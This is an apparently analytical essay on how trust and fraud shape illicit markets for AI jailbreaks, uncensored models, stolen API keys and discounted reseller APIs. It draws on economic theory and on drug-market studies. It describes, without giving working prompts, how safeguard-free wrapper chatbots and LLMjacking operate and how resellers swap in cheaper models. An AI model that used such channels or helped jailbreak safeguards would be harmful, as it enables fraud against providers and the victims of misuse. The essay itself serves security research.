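# How trust between buyers and sellers shapes the illicit trade in jailbreaks, uncensored models and stolen AI access

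## What is sold, where, and why trust is a problem

The illicit trade in artificial intelligence covers three goods. Jailbreaks are prompts or methods that get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. Uncensored models are models with published weights that either never had refusals or have had them removed. The third good is access to commercial models such as ChatGPT and Claude, through stolen accounts or unapproved resellers. Buyers and sellers mostly know each other by pseudonym, and neither can take a dispute to court. Instead, they rely on ratings, deposits, recommendations and money held by a third party, as older illicit markets do, chiefly those for drugs and stolen passwords. How well these methods work for AI goods affects how many customers get something usable, and therefore how much misuse to expect from the trade.

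### One purchase

Okta's *Free tokens for sale*, a 2026 study by a company that sells login security, describes a small sale that shows most of the trust problems in this trade. Sellers on criminal forums were advertising accounts with an AI video company that offered free trials. One seller asked $40 in Tether, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, for a "created" account, meaning one the seller had newly registered. The seller said this was better than a hacked account because the provider was more likely to shut a hacked one down. The seller then provided a username and password and falsely promised that the account would become a paid membership when the trial ended. The seller had cheated customers before and had already been banned from BreachForums, a well-known criminal forum.

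A buyer can hardly check whether an advertised account is new or stolen, and a seller of stolen accounts could write the same advertisement as a seller of new ones. No bank will reverse a cryptocurrency transfer, so a buyer who pays first may get nothing. *Malla* (Lin, Cui et al., 2024) reports that when the researchers tried to buy criminal chatbots to study, three sellers took the money and sent nothing. Paying after delivery would shift the risk to the seller, because the buyer could log in, change the password and keep the money, or use the account for a week and then demand a refund because it "never worked". Sellers also worry about who the buyer is. One vendor in the same study refused the sale after the researchers asked what the product could do, suspecting that they were "white hats", or security researchers.

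Receiving a working login assures a buyer of less than receiving a parcel does, because the seller still has the login and can sell it to other people or take the account back. The account also stops working eventually. The provider may have detected abuse, the trial may have expired, or the seller may have known all along that it would last only a fortnight. These look much the same to the buyer, so it is hard to say whether the seller deserves a bad rating. The ban removed this seller from one venue but did not stop the business.

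### What the buyer receives

A jailbreak is usually a text that the buyer pastes into a chat with an ordinary model. It works until the provider changes the model or its filters. Two of the earliest products that Lin and colleagues found, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, relied on jailbreak prompts and cost ten of the tokens that members of one forum trade among themselves. Text is awkward to sell because a seller who shows it to prove that it works has given it away, and every customer can pass it on.

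An uncensored model can reach the buyer in two forms, one of which is a file. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and no provider can withdraw the file once it is on the buyer's own machine. Using it takes some skill and suitable hardware, but it can be free. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use uncensored models, describes forum members who post free instructions for people looking for an alternative to the paid services.

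The other form is a hosted service. The customer gets a login to a chat window but cannot see what the seller runs behind it. It may be an uncensored model. It may also be a wrapper, which is sold as a special criminal model but forwards requests to an ordinary one with added instructions. Lin and colleagues examined the traffic of BadGPT, which cost $120 a month, and found that it ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

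The third good is a working credential: a username and password, a session token (the small file that keeps a browser logged in), or an API key, which gives the buyer use of a commercial model through a paid account billed to its owner. Some credentials are stolen. LLMjacking is the use or resale of model access at the expense of a victim whose keys, accounts or servers have been taken over. Other credentials belong to accounts that the seller opened in bulk to collect free trial credits. Brokers also buy unused credits from start-ups, as Lenhard (2026), in *Who Are the Token Brokers?*, found by writing to some of them.

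Many customers buy access through a reseller API and never hold the provider's credential. This third-party service passes requests to commercial models, often at a discount and without the provider's permission. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes how customers pay in cryptocurrency, receive a key that works only with the reseller, and send every prompt through the reseller's system. Discounts commonly run from 70 to 90 per cent. In exchange, customers accept that the reseller can read everything and may sell it, that service may stop without notice, and that the reseller may secretly send requests for an expensive model to a cheap one. This substitution is hard to detect because the customer still gets an answer.

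Not all these buyers are criminals. Okta lists price and regional restrictions among the main reasons for buying, and people in China often cannot use the leading American models directly. Kirk suggests that some customers may not realise they are breaking the provider's terms of service.

### Where the goods change hands

Cryptomarkets, which are market sites on an anonymity network such as Tor, give buyers the most protection. They have listings, ratings, escrow and payment in cryptocurrency. Most of what researchers know about them comes from the drug trade. Nautilus' *How Darknet Sellers Build Trust* (2017), an excerpt from a book by Rachel Botsman, describes a typical vendor's page, which shows the number of completed transactions, the vendor's registration date and last login, and the refund policy. After a delivery, the buyer leaves a rating out of five, which the vendor cannot delete.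 These public records of a seller's past trades form a reputation system. A pseudonym with two thousand good sales is worth money, and a seller who cheats risks losing that value. Ratings run suspiciously high, possibly because unhappy customers are less likely to leave one.

Escrow addresses the problem of who goes first. The buyer pays the market, which holds the money until the buyer confirms delivery or a moderator settles a dispute in the seller's favor. This protects both sides as long as the buyer can judge the goods before the market pays the seller. But a buyer who confirms that a key works has no claim if it stops working a few days later.

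Many markets also ask sellers for a deposit, which they forfeit if they cheat. This deters people who register a new name for each fraud, because each name requires another deposit. It is less effective against a seller who can collect far more than the deposit in a weekend.

None of this prevents an exit scam, in which a seller or a market's operator trades honestly, builds trust, and then disappears with customers' money. A seller uses good ratings to attract orders and then ships nothing. An operator can do more damage by emptying the escrow account, which the operator controls. Buyers who use escrow therefore have to trust whoever runs the site instead of each seller.

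Hacking forums are discussion boards with a section for sales. Some offer escrow through an administrator or a trusted member, and some accept deposits, but members rely more on vouching, which means stating publicly that a product works or that a seller is honest. Sellers often encourage this by giving away a free "vouch copy", and Lin and colleagues obtained two of their nine working samples that way. These vouches are weak evidence because the person vouching got the product for free and may be the seller's friend or the seller under a second name. Forums can post warnings about "rippers", slang for sellers who take payment and deliver nothing or something worthless, and close their accounts.

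AI products sold on cryptomarkets and forums have fairly limited track records. Lin and colleagues collected 13,353 listings from nine cryptomarkets and forums and found 25 that advertised criminal chatbots, on two of the cryptomarkets and three of the forums. Only ten of the 25 had any feedback. Most of the sellers' accounts were created after February 2023 and seemed to exist mainly to advertise these products.

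On Telegram and Discord, messaging services where anyone can open a channel, the seller usually runs the channel, decides which reviews appear and can delete complaints, so the buyer has little to go on except the seller's promises. Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* mentions round-the-clock support and money-back guarantees. 龙's *黑客盯上AI“金矿”* reports, from an interview with Google's chief threat analyst, that some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider bans the account. Such guarantees depend on the seller still being there, and willing to honor them, when the customer comes back. According to Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in*, vendors of stolen logins also give away some of their stock to attract subscribers. These samples at least show that the vendor has real goods.

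Much of the trade can take place on public platforms. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes resellers in a Beijing office building who advertise on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram and take payment in yuan over WeChat or Alipay. Taobao is a mainstream shopping site with its own buyer ratings, so these sellers can benefit from the trust buyers place in a legal marketplace. Other sellers have little besides a professional-looking website of their own to suggest that they are reliable. The seller may also have to trust the buyer. One of the brokers Lenhard contacted bills customers after they have used the service, so the broker bears the risk of non-payment.

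### From criminal chatbots to resold access

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The first listing Lin and colleagues found for a criminal chatbot was for CodeGPT, on 12 April 2023. The better-known WormGPT and FraudGPT came out in July, and the number of listings rose from two to twelve within July and August. WormGPT's seller soon announced its closure, blaming press attention. In January 2024 OpenAI retired two old models, and three of the criminal products stopped working because they depended on them.

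*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of cybercrime forums, found that developers kept advertising new criminal chatbots on most of the major forums until late 2024. The same forums had been discussing the resale of OpenAI credit since 2023, so the trade in access is about as old as the trade in these chatbots, though it grew later.

The security company Sysdig dates the emergence of LLMjacking to May 2024. By September, its *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) described thieves selling access to people whom providers had banned and to customers in sanctioned countries. Cohen and Fogel's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (2026) reports 35,000 attack sessions on decoy servers over 40 days between December 2025 and January 2026, and links some of them to an operation that sold stolen access through a marketplace.

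By November 2026 the business had a supply chain. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on break-ins that Google's Mandiant unit investigated. It found that some criminals break into accounts while others pool and resell the access, according to Muncaster (2026) in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. This is vendor specialisation, in which sellers handle one good or one step and buy the rest from others. One such service offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, while a victim company ran up almost $1 million in charges, according to Sugue (2026) in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*. Sellers also continued to defraud buyers. In the same month, Белый (2026), in *Код вне доступа*, reported in the newspaper Izvestia that Russians were overpaying for Claude accounts with no assurance that they could use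 the model.

### What researchers can observe

The most important figure is the number of people who obtain a working product through these channels and use it to cause harm. No available record shows this number directly, and every substitute measure is flawed.

Drug cryptomarkets have left the fullest sales records, including hundreds of thousands of ratings. But drugs differ from jailbreaks, which can stop working when an AI company updates its software. When a market closes, researchers can see what buyers and sellers do without their ratings, although they lose track of anyone who moves to a private channel. Markets for stolen credentials and hacking services handle goods much more like a stolen AI access key, but outsiders mostly see only the advertisements, and some advertised goods never sell or never existed.

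Forum conversations are evidence of interest. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussion on the Dread forum, counted 109 mentions of names such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, but a mention could be a recommendation, a question or a complaint about a scam. Test purchases come closest to the customer's experience, but there are few of them, sellers turn away people who look like researchers, and the results quickly go out of date. Lin and colleagues made their purchases in 2023, and nobody would now choose the models involved.

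Security companies can see stolen access from the victim's side, which academics rarely can. But they also sell protection against it, and Hughes and colleagues warn that such firms have clear incentives to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. This applies to Okta, Sysdig and Google, and is a reason to trust their case details more than their statements about scale. Download counts for free models and shared prompts cover far more people than any of these sources, but they don't show whether a downloader is a fraudster or a hobbyist, or whether ten downloads came from ten people or one.

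## What economic theory predicts for each good

The records are very incomplete, so this section sets out what economic theory predicts before turning to what buyers and sellers did. The predictions come mostly from two old ideas. One explains how a market can fail when buyers cannot judge quality, and the other explains when a seller will deliver even though nobody can force them to.

### The market for lemons

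*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars as its example. The owner of a used car knows whether it is good or a "lemon", American slang for a bad car, but the buyer does not. Good cars and lemons therefore sell at the same price, which reflects the average quality of the cars on offer. That price is too low for some owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw their cars.

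In Akerlof's numerical version, the quality of the cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value the same car at one and a half times as much, so both sides would gain if every car were sold. But at a price of 1, only owners whose cars have a quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5, so a buyer values it at 0.75, which is less than the price. The same happens at any other price, so nobody buys a car.

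Besides taking money from cheated customers, dishonesty therefore prevents sales that honest sellers and willing buyers would have made. In an illicit trade, everyone else benefits from these lost sales, because each one means one fewer customer with a working product.

Most markets avoid this collapse. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licences among the remedies. Guarantees move the risk to the seller, and brand names let disappointed customers punish a seller by going elsewhere. Criminal markets have rough equivalents in replacement promises, well-known pseudonyms and moderators' approval. But no court enforces a guarantee in these markets, so its value depends on what the seller would lose by breaking it.

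### When it pays to be honest

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the prospect of future sales is enough to keep a seller honest. In a simplified version of their argument, a seller makes one sale per period at price p, and delivering the goods costs c. The seller gives the next sale a weight d, between 0 and 1, relative to a sale today. This weight is low for impatient sellers and for those who expect the police, the AI provider or the collapse of the market to end their business soon.

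An honest seller earns p − c now, d times that amount next period, d² times that amount in the period after, and so on. The total is (p − c)/(1 − d). A seller who takes the money and sends nothing earns p once and, if everyone hears about it, never sells again. Delivering pays when

(p − c)/(1 − d) ≥ p, which is the same as d ≥ c/p.

Suppose the price is 10 and delivery costs 6, so c/p is 0.6. For a seller with a d of 0.5, honest trade is worth 4/0.5 = 8 and cheating is worth 10, so the seller cheats. With a d of 0.7, honest trade is worth about 13, so the seller delivers. The two options are worth the same when d equals c/p, which is 0.6 here.

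A wide profit margin therefore protects the buyer. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of delivery, c/p rises to 1 and no seller is patient enough to stay honest. Klein and Leffler concluded that sellers must earn a premium above their costs. Without it, they argued, sellers have nothing to lose by cheating, and buyers who understand this will pay only for the lowest quality. A low price is a bad sign unless the seller's costs are lower still. A reseller who buys access for 25 and sells it for 30 needs a d of at least 0.83, whereas a thief who got the same access for almost nothing could charge 30 and have good reason to deliver.

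Escrow makes cheating less profitable, and in theory it can help a lot even if it fails to block many of a cheat's payments. If it blocks half of them, cheating brings in 5 on average instead of 10. The condition becomes 4/(1 − d) ≥ 5, and the threshold for d falls from 0.6 to 0.2. If it blocked 60 per cent, cheating would bring in 4 on average, the same as the profit on one honest sale, so even a seller who expected no future sales would gain nothing by cheating.

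Klein and Leffler assumed that all customers learn of a fraud and that the cheat cannot return to the same trade under a new name. Both assumptions fit the internet badly. If m is the chance that a fraud ends the seller's business, the threshold for a seller choosing between always delivering and always cheating becomes c/(c + m(p − c)). With the numbers above, the threshold is 0.6 if every fraud ends the business, 0.75 if half do, and 0.94 if only one in ten does. Few people running a criminal business can count on a future secure enough to reach 0.94.

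Sellers can also escape a bad reputation by changing names. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) showed that a good deal of cooperation can survive when people can change names freely, but only if established members treat newcomers badly until they have "paid their dues". A deposit is one way to pay those dues in cash. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026), a study of a forum trade in tools that hide malicious software from antivirus programs, found that moderators closed suspect sellers' threads and demanded deposits of $500 to $1,500 before reopening them. A seller of $60 subscriptions could recover a $1,500 deposit by cheating 25 customers.

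### Prompts and model files

Copying a prompt costs nothing, so c and the threshold are both zero. Theory therefore predicts that sellers who really have a working jailbreak will usually deliver it, since even a small chance of another sale is reason enough.

The buyer risks getting a prompt that doesn't work, stops working a week later, or is a copy of one that anybody could have found for free. Promises of updates also bring back the problem of non-delivery. Finding a new jailbreak after a provider has blocked the old one takes effort, so c is no longer zero, and the seller may prefer to disappear.

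Sellers have difficulty showing a prompt without giving it away, which is a case of the disclosure paradox that Arrow (1962) described in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. Buyers do not know what information is worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. Arrow suggested that buyers might instead go by the average value of similar information they had bought before. Akerlof's car buyers do much the same, so the disclosure paradox leads back to the lemons problem. Sellers can partly avoid the paradox by showing what the prompt does without showing the prompt. A screenshot is easy to fake, but a live demonstration on a request the buyer chooses is fairly good evidence.

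Arrow also pointed out that any single buyer can copy the information and end the seller's monopoly. *Reselling Information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2020) models how this affects the price. In its simplest example, one seller has information worth 1 to each of two buyers. If resale were impossible, each buyer would bargain the price to 1/2. With resale, the first buyer becomes a second seller, and competition for the remaining buyer pushes the price close to zero. Both buyers foresee this, so each would rather wait and buy second. The seller's best response is to refuse to deal with one buyer until the other has paid, which brings in 1/2 from the first sale and almost nothing after it. Having more buyers does not help much, because the seller can still get a substantial price from only one of them.

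Ali and colleagues found that the seller can avoid this problem by collecting everyone's money before releasing anything. With two buyers, the seller first sells one of them a token with no value of its own, then sells the information to the other for a substantial price. After that, the token holder can get the information for almost nothing. The token is worth buying because its owner avoids paying the full price, and the seller earns as much as if resale were impossible. A public list of who had paid would work equally well.

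This solution assumes that the seller has the information. On a forum where nobody can be sure of that, a stranger who asks everyone to pay before anyone sees the goods could be a fraudster, so buyers would want somebody they trust to hold the money. Failing that, the owner of a good prompt can give it away to gain status or attract customers, share it with a few partners, or keep it hidden inside a service. A wrapper hides the prompt in this way, since its customers receive the answers but never see the added instructions. Many wrappers are deceptive, but hiding the prompt also solves the resale problem.

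An uncensored model file is just as easy to copy, and it also keeps working. One generous person can therefore supply everyone more or less permanently, so paid sales of the file should be rare. Some people may still pay because they do not know about the free versions or want help with installation. Escrow does little for these buyers, who need to know whether the file is any good and whether it contains something harmful. To judge that, they rely on the publisher's reputation and on reviews by people who have used the file.

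### Hosted models

Buyers can punish only the cheating they notice. In economics, "experience goods" are products whose quality buyers discover by using them, such as restaurant meals. With "credence goods", buyers may be unable to judge the quality even after use. *Contesting fake news* (2025), a theoretical paper on labelling, uses the narrower term "label credence goods" for products with attributes that stay undetected after consumption.

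A hosted model combines the two. Customers soon find out whether it answers requests that ordinary chatbots refuse, but they cannot easily tell which model wrote the answer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists substitutes a provider might use, including a smaller model from the same family, a compressed version of the advertised model, or a model from another family. Each substituted request saves the operator money. If the substitute costs almost nothing to run and customers find out one time in ten, the threshold is 0.94, using the numbers above. Small operators are also unlikely to meet so high a threshold, because they have less reputation to lose, as *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) observes of model providers in general.

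There is some evidence that resellers do substitute cheaper models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested three reseller APIs and found that 11 of 24 model connections failed an identity check. A failed check is good evidence of substitution but does not prove it, and three popular services may not represent the rest. Of the 17 services the researchers identified, 15 belonged to individuals who disclosed no clear identity, and four had closed by the time the results were written up. An anonymous operator who may have only about a year left in business has little reason to pay for the expensive model.

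Better testing could change this. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on the odd preferences that models show when asked to pick a number, letter or color at random. The tester asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with those of the genuine model. The 250 requests cost less than five cents. For the four models in the cost analysis, the test was correct more than 99.5 per cent of the time.

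The people who most need this test may be unable to run it. It requires trusted access to the genuine model, and many customers use a reseller because they cannot get that access. A reseller who recognises the test questions can also pass by sending only those to the genuine model, and a change in settings or a hidden instruction can make the genuine model fail. An independent tester who published results could help customers who lack access, much as licensing does in Akerlof's account. Zhang and colleagues report that platforms offering such tests have begun to appear.

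None of this helps the buyer of a supposedly unique criminal chatbot, since there is no genuine copy to compare it with. The buyer can judge only whether its answers are useful, but that may be all that matters. Someone who wants a convincing fraudulent email, for example, probably doesn't care which model wrote it. A mislabelled chatbot can still work, so the share of mislabelled products is a poor measure of how many customers could do harm.

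Theory favors short subscriptions and small prepaid balances for this good. If customers pay weekly instead of yearly, a seller who cheats gets less from each of them, and the next payment is soon enough that the seller cares about losing it. A free trial helps for the same reason it does with a legal product, although the operator could run a better model during the trial than afterwards.

### Stolen keys and accounts

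A stolen key is the easiest of these goods to check on delivery because the buyer can try it, but it may stop working within days. Some sellers promise replacements, and the extra keys add to their cost of honest delivery.

Suppose a month of access sells for 30 and each key costs the seller 5. If one key lasts the month, c is 5 and the threshold is about 0.17. If the customer is likely to need three keys, c is 15 and the threshold is 0.5. So a replacement guarantee is worth most to the buyer when keys stop working quickly, which is also when the seller has the most reason to break it.

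Escrow helps only modestly if the market releases the money as soon as the first key works. The seller has to send that key but can keep the remaining 25 and vanish. The seller then stays honest only if 15/(1 − d) ≥ 25, which lowers the threshold for d from 0.5 to 0.4. Holding the money for the full month would protect the buyer better but expose the seller to refund claims that are false or that result from the buyer's own heavy use of the key.

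Selling the same key to several people shortens its life, because each buyer adds to a bill that the victim may notice. A reseller API avoids much of this trouble because the operator keeps many keys behind one connection and replaces the dead ones, possibly without the customer noticing. The customer gets steadier access, but perhaps to a cheaper model.

### Rippers and the two tiers

Why would someone advertise stolen access at a small fraction of its official price? In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, Herley and Florêncio asked the same question about stolen credit card numbers, which were advertised in chat channels in the 2000s. Asking prices ran from 50 cents to $12, even for cards with thousands of dollars available. They argued that the channels were full of rippers, sellers who cheated their buyers. Because buyers expected to lose money on many purchases, they would pay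 only a low price for each one, and in effect the rippers taxed the whole market.

They illustrated this with a card number that sold for $3.50. A typical fraud was worth $350, but if banks stopped 90 per cent of attempts, a genuine number was worth $35 on average. Buyers who wanted to double their money would need an average return of $7 per purchase, which they would get if only one number in five was genuine. On 1,000 sales, honest sellers would earn $700 and rippers $2,800.

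Traders can avoid this tax by dealing repeatedly with a reliable partner. Herley and Florêncio therefore expected the trade to split into two tiers. Organised groups would keep the valuable goods and deal among themselves, where researchers rarely see them. The open channels would contain newcomers, people with goods they could not use themselves, and the rippers who cheated both.

The figure of 80 per cent is only an illustration, since none of the studies behind it had observed a completed sale. It also depends heavily on the assumptions. If banks had stopped 98 per cent of attempts, a genuine number would have been worth $7, and the same price would have made sense even with no rippers. Prices can therefore be low because the goods are hard to use or do not last, even when sellers are honest.

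A low price is only weak evidence of fraud when the good is stolen AI access. A thief with a bank password could try to take the money, so an offer to sell the password cheaply looks suspicious. A thief with the key to a company's AI account has no cash to take and probably has little personal use for thousands of dollars' worth of model output. The key may also stop working by the end of the week, so selling it at a 90 per cent discount makes sense. Openly advertised jailbreaks warrant more suspicion. The more people use a jailbreak, the sooner the provider is likely to block it, so anyone with an exceptionally good one has reason to share it only with friends.

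The main objection to Herley and Florêncio is that criminal markets have improved since those chat channels. *Then and Now* (Allodi, Corradin and Massacci) compared a failed forum market for stolen cards with a busy one for software exploits and found that the busy one had rules much like eBay's. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) describes a forum market that punished rippers and where most sellers used escrow. Card forums had also partly caught up. *All Your Cards Are Belong To Us* (2016) found that their reputation systems varied in quality, from a count of positive minus negative feedback to special titles that an administrator awarded on unpublished criteria.

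Some of these rules concern the honesty of administrators. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) includes escrow fees among the features that may discourage administrators from running off with the money. An administrator who earns a fee on every trade has future income to lose by cheating, as an established seller does. One of the card forums charged 15 per cent.

These findings show that rippers do not ruin every criminal market, but they are consistent with much of the two-tier argument. In the 2017 study, researchers needed about six months to build a credible profile and gain entry to the market. Such a market is closer to Herley and Florêncio's upper tier than to a chat channel that anyone can join under a new name. Good rules also do not guarantee good behavior. In *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service*, a buyer complains that a vendor ignored the forum's escrow service.

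For AI goods, the amount of cheating should depend heavily on where the sale takes place. A Telegram channel controlled by the seller is much like the old chat channels, and theory predicts plenty of cheating there. Cheating should be less common when thieves supply keys in bulk to the same few resellers, because each side has a valuable relationship to lose.

Herley and Florêncio also warned against measuring a market by its advertisements. The security company Symantec had counted card-related goods with a total asking price of $163 million and estimated their potential worth at $5.3 billion, but nobody knew how much had sold. A spam campaign of 350 million emails that other researchers tracked produced only 28 sales, worth $2,731.88. Crime that earns little can still do a lot of harm, and storing, filtering and deleting the spam cost far more than the campaign brought in. Similarly, someone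 who overpays for a mediocre criminal chatbot and never earns the money back could still use it to send many fraudulent messages.

### Predictions

The table applies these arguments to each good. Hosted criminal models and reseller APIs have separate rows because only the reseller's customers can compare what they receive with a genuine model. A lasting market in which strangers paid well for plain-text jailbreaks would count against the theory. So would anonymous resellers who kept supplying an expensive model when nobody could check which model they were supplying.

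| Good | Main risk to the buyer | Device expected to matter | Expected form of sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompt | It fails, soon stops working, or is free elsewhere | Live demonstrations and the seller's record; escrow adds little | Free sharing, small private groups, or use inside a paid service |
| Uncensored model as a file | Poor quality or hidden malicious code | The publisher's name and public reviews | Free download, with occasional payment for help |
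| Hosted criminal model | An ordinary model under a false name | Free trials and ratings, which reveal usefulness but not identity | Short subscriptions |
| Stolen key or account | Early shutdown, or other buyers using the same key | Escrow for the first login, then replacements from a seller who wants repeat business | Cheap single sales to strangers; bulk sales to regular partners |
| Reseller API | A cheaper model than advertised, or sudden closure | Independent tests and small prepaid balances | Pay-as-you-go credit or subscriptions to pooled access |

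## Sales records from drug markets

Drug cryptomarkets display much of what the theory covers, including the price of every listing, the seller's ratings, and whether the buyer has to pay in advance. Researchers copy these pages with automated programs and look for patterns. If trust is worth money, sellers with good records should be able to charge more, sell more, or require payment before they ship.

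### Do better-rated sellers charge more?

The best-known early study of how ratings affect prices, *Order without law* (Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten, 2017), used data from Silk Road, the first modern cryptomarket. It found that sellers raised their prices as good ratings came in and cut them after bad ones. By its estimate (0.02 on logarithmic scales), a seller whose positive ratings doubled would charge only about 1.4 per cent more for the same drugs. According to *Uncertainty and risk* (Munksgaard and Tzanetakis, 2022), Hardy and Norgaard (2016) found no consistent pattern of this kind in cannabis prices in the United States.

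Munksgaard and Tzanetakis then tested the idea on two later markets, Empire Market and Silk Road 3.1, using about 92,000 observations of cannabis, cocaine and heroin listings made between May 2018 and January 2020. Many listings were observed more than once, so they could see whether sellers changed a product's price as ratings accumulated. They ran a separate model for each drug on each market, six in all. More positive ratings went with significantly higher prices in two models, where doubling the number of positive ratings went with an increase of only about 1 per cent. More negative ratings went with lower prices in three models and, unexpectedly, with higher prices in two.

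They also applied two earlier methods to their own data, and the results show how much the estimated effect of ratings on price depends on the comparison used. The table converts their estimates into the change in price when a seller's positive ratings double.

| Comparison | Change in price |
|---|---|
| Different sellers at one moment, as in Espinosa (2019) | 4 to 9 per cent higher |
| The same seller over time, with all drugs in one model, as in Przepiorka and colleagues | 1 to 3 per cent higher |
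| The same seller over time, with a separate model for each drug | From 3 per cent lower to 4 per cent higher |
| The same listing over time, the main method of Munksgaard and Tzanetakis | From no change to 1 per cent higher |

The price premium for good ratings mostly disappears as the sales being compared become more alike. A seller with a source of unusually good cocaine can charge more for it and will also please customers, so high prices and good ratings appear together even if nobody pays extra for the ratings. Following a single listing over time removes most of this problem, but it could miss a real premium if sellers factor their reputation into the first price and seldom change it.

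Even the larger estimates are small compared with the price differences between products. Cannabis that sellers described as grown outdoors cost about a third less than the regular kind, and brands diverted from legal shops cost over 50 per cent more.

This is weaker evidence against the theory than it may seem. Klein and Leffler argued that honest sellers need to charge more than their costs, not more than dishonest sellers, who can copy their prices. The reward for honesty may be more customers or a longer career, and Munksgaard and Tzanetakis suggest that busy sellers may even cut prices to avoid holding a large stock of drugs.

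Sales numbers give some support for this. *Trust intermediary in a cryptomarket for illegal drugs* (Andrei, Barrera and colleagues, 2023) examines AlphaBay, a very large market, between March 2015 and January 2017. Across listings by the same seller, a doubling of the seller's negative reviews went with roughly 7 per cent fewer sales per listing. Positive reviews made no clear difference, which makes sense on a site where nearly everyone has good reviews, since buyers learn very little from one more.

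### When quality is hard to check

The value of a good reputation may also depend on the product. Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie (2025), in *The Risk Creates the Reward*, tested this with 10,465 sales on Silk Road 3.1 between January 2017 and February 2018, involving 82 seller accounts and 4,809 buyer accounts. They used the prices buyers paid rather than listed prices. The market had just wiped its old accounts, so reputations started largely from scratch.

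The researchers measured reputation in two ways, as the share of a seller's ratings that were five-star and as the share of the previous month's reviews whose wording was positive. They compared sales by the same seller, adjusting for month, drug type and order size. Neither measure had a detectable effect on prices overall.

Prices rose more steeply with positive reviews for non-prescription drugs than for prescription drugs. A buyer can compare the markings on a branded pill with published pictures, but can tell almost nothing about the purity of a white powder from a photograph. For each ten-point rise in the share of five-star ratings, the price of non-prescription drugs rose by about 7 per cent relative to prescription drugs. For positive wording, the figure was about 8 per cent. With few positive reviews, a typical non-prescription sale was worth $82 less than a prescription sale, but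 at the highest level of positive reviews in the data, it was worth $22 more.

Holtkamp and colleagues also expected reputation to matter more for drugs with heavier legal penalties, but found no consistent sign of this. Buyers seem to use a seller's record mainly to judge what they will receive. This fits the theory well, but the evidence is limited. Only about a tenth of the sales were of prescription drugs. These differ from street drugs in more than how easily a buyer can check them, and pills can be convincing fakes.

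If the result is right, reputation should matter less for a stolen AI key, which the buyer can test immediately, than for a hosted model whose identity the buyer cannot confirm. But drug buyers eventually learn something about quality by taking the drug. If customers of a hosted model never discover which model answered them, later buyers cannot learn it from their ratings.

Holtkamp and colleagues cite a review by Jiao, Przepiorka and Buskens (2021) of earlier studies of online markets. The review found that good reputations raised prices on average, but about 41 per cent of the studies found no effect or a negative one.

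### Ratings for digital goods

Most of this research leaves out the goods that most resemble stolen AI access, but *Rain Drop, Drop Top, Putting These Pounds in Your Mailbox* (Taylor, 2026), a master's thesis at Pennsylvania State University, includes them. It uses 43,208 AlphaBay listings that other researchers copied over three days in January 2017, and compares sellers who had a perfect rating with those who did not.

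Perfect ratings went with higher prices in 15 of 16 product categories. The premium was about 31 per cent for cannabis and 67 per cent for stimulants. It was 33 per cent for guides and tutorials, 52 per cent for digital products such as e-books and game keys, 87 per cent for software and security products, and 135 per cent for fraud products, which include stolen accounts and card details. (Taylor gives lower figures, because the thesis reads logarithmic coefficients directly as percentages.)

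There are good reasons to distrust these premiums, which are far larger than those in the studies that followed sellers over time. Taylor could adjust for the weight of a drug, but stolen accounts have no equivalent measure of size. Prices in the fraud category ranged from one cent to $2,990. If sellers with perfect ratings tended to offer bigger bundles or richer accounts, the analysis would show a premium for trust even if buyers paid none.

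A perfect rating may also be a sign of few sales. If 1 per cent of customers complain, whoever the seller is, a seller with 20 ratings has an 82 per cent chance of a perfect record, while a seller with 300 has a 5 per cent chance. Expensive goods usually sell less often than cheap ones, so their sellers would have perfect records more often even if no buyer looked at the ratings. Taylor allowed for the market's own ranking of each seller, which partly reflects experience, but this probably does not remove the problem.

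The data also lacked sellers' names, so one seller with fifty listings counted as fifty separate cases, which makes the results look more certain than they are. When Taylor used the wording of reviews instead of ratings, positive wording went with higher prices in only 8 of the 16 categories. The thesis is a useful sign that buyers of digital goods may care about reputation, but its percentages are not a reliable estimate of how much.

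One of its simpler figures, the number of sales per piece of feedback, may be more useful. Cannabis listings averaged about 1.7, while guides and tutorials averaged about 40. A few extreme listings could account for much of that gap. Still, people who buy a cheap file seem less likely to rate it, which leaves later buyers with less information and makes feedback a poor way to count sales of such goods.

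### Why escrow can look harmful

Escrow protects buyers but delays payment to sellers. In the meantime, the cryptocurrency may lose value, the police may seize the market's funds, or the operator may steal them.

Sellers therefore have reason to charge more for escrow, and they did so on Silk Road 3.1. Munksgaard and Tzanetakis found that when buyers paid in full in advance, prices were about 6 per cent lower for cannabis, 3 per cent lower for heroin and 1 per cent lower for cocaine. For a gram of cannabis, that meant about $12.30 instead of $13.

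These discounts give a rough idea of how much fraud a buyer would have to expect before preferring escrow. If escrow always refunded missing parcels, a buyer who cared only about average cost would accept a 6 per cent discount for paying in advance as long as the chance of losing the money was below 6 per cent. The discounts suggest that buyers did not expect these sellers to cheat often. They are weak evidence about unfamiliar sellers, who would have had more trouble getting anyone to pay in advance, and they come from asking prices, which some buyers may have refused.

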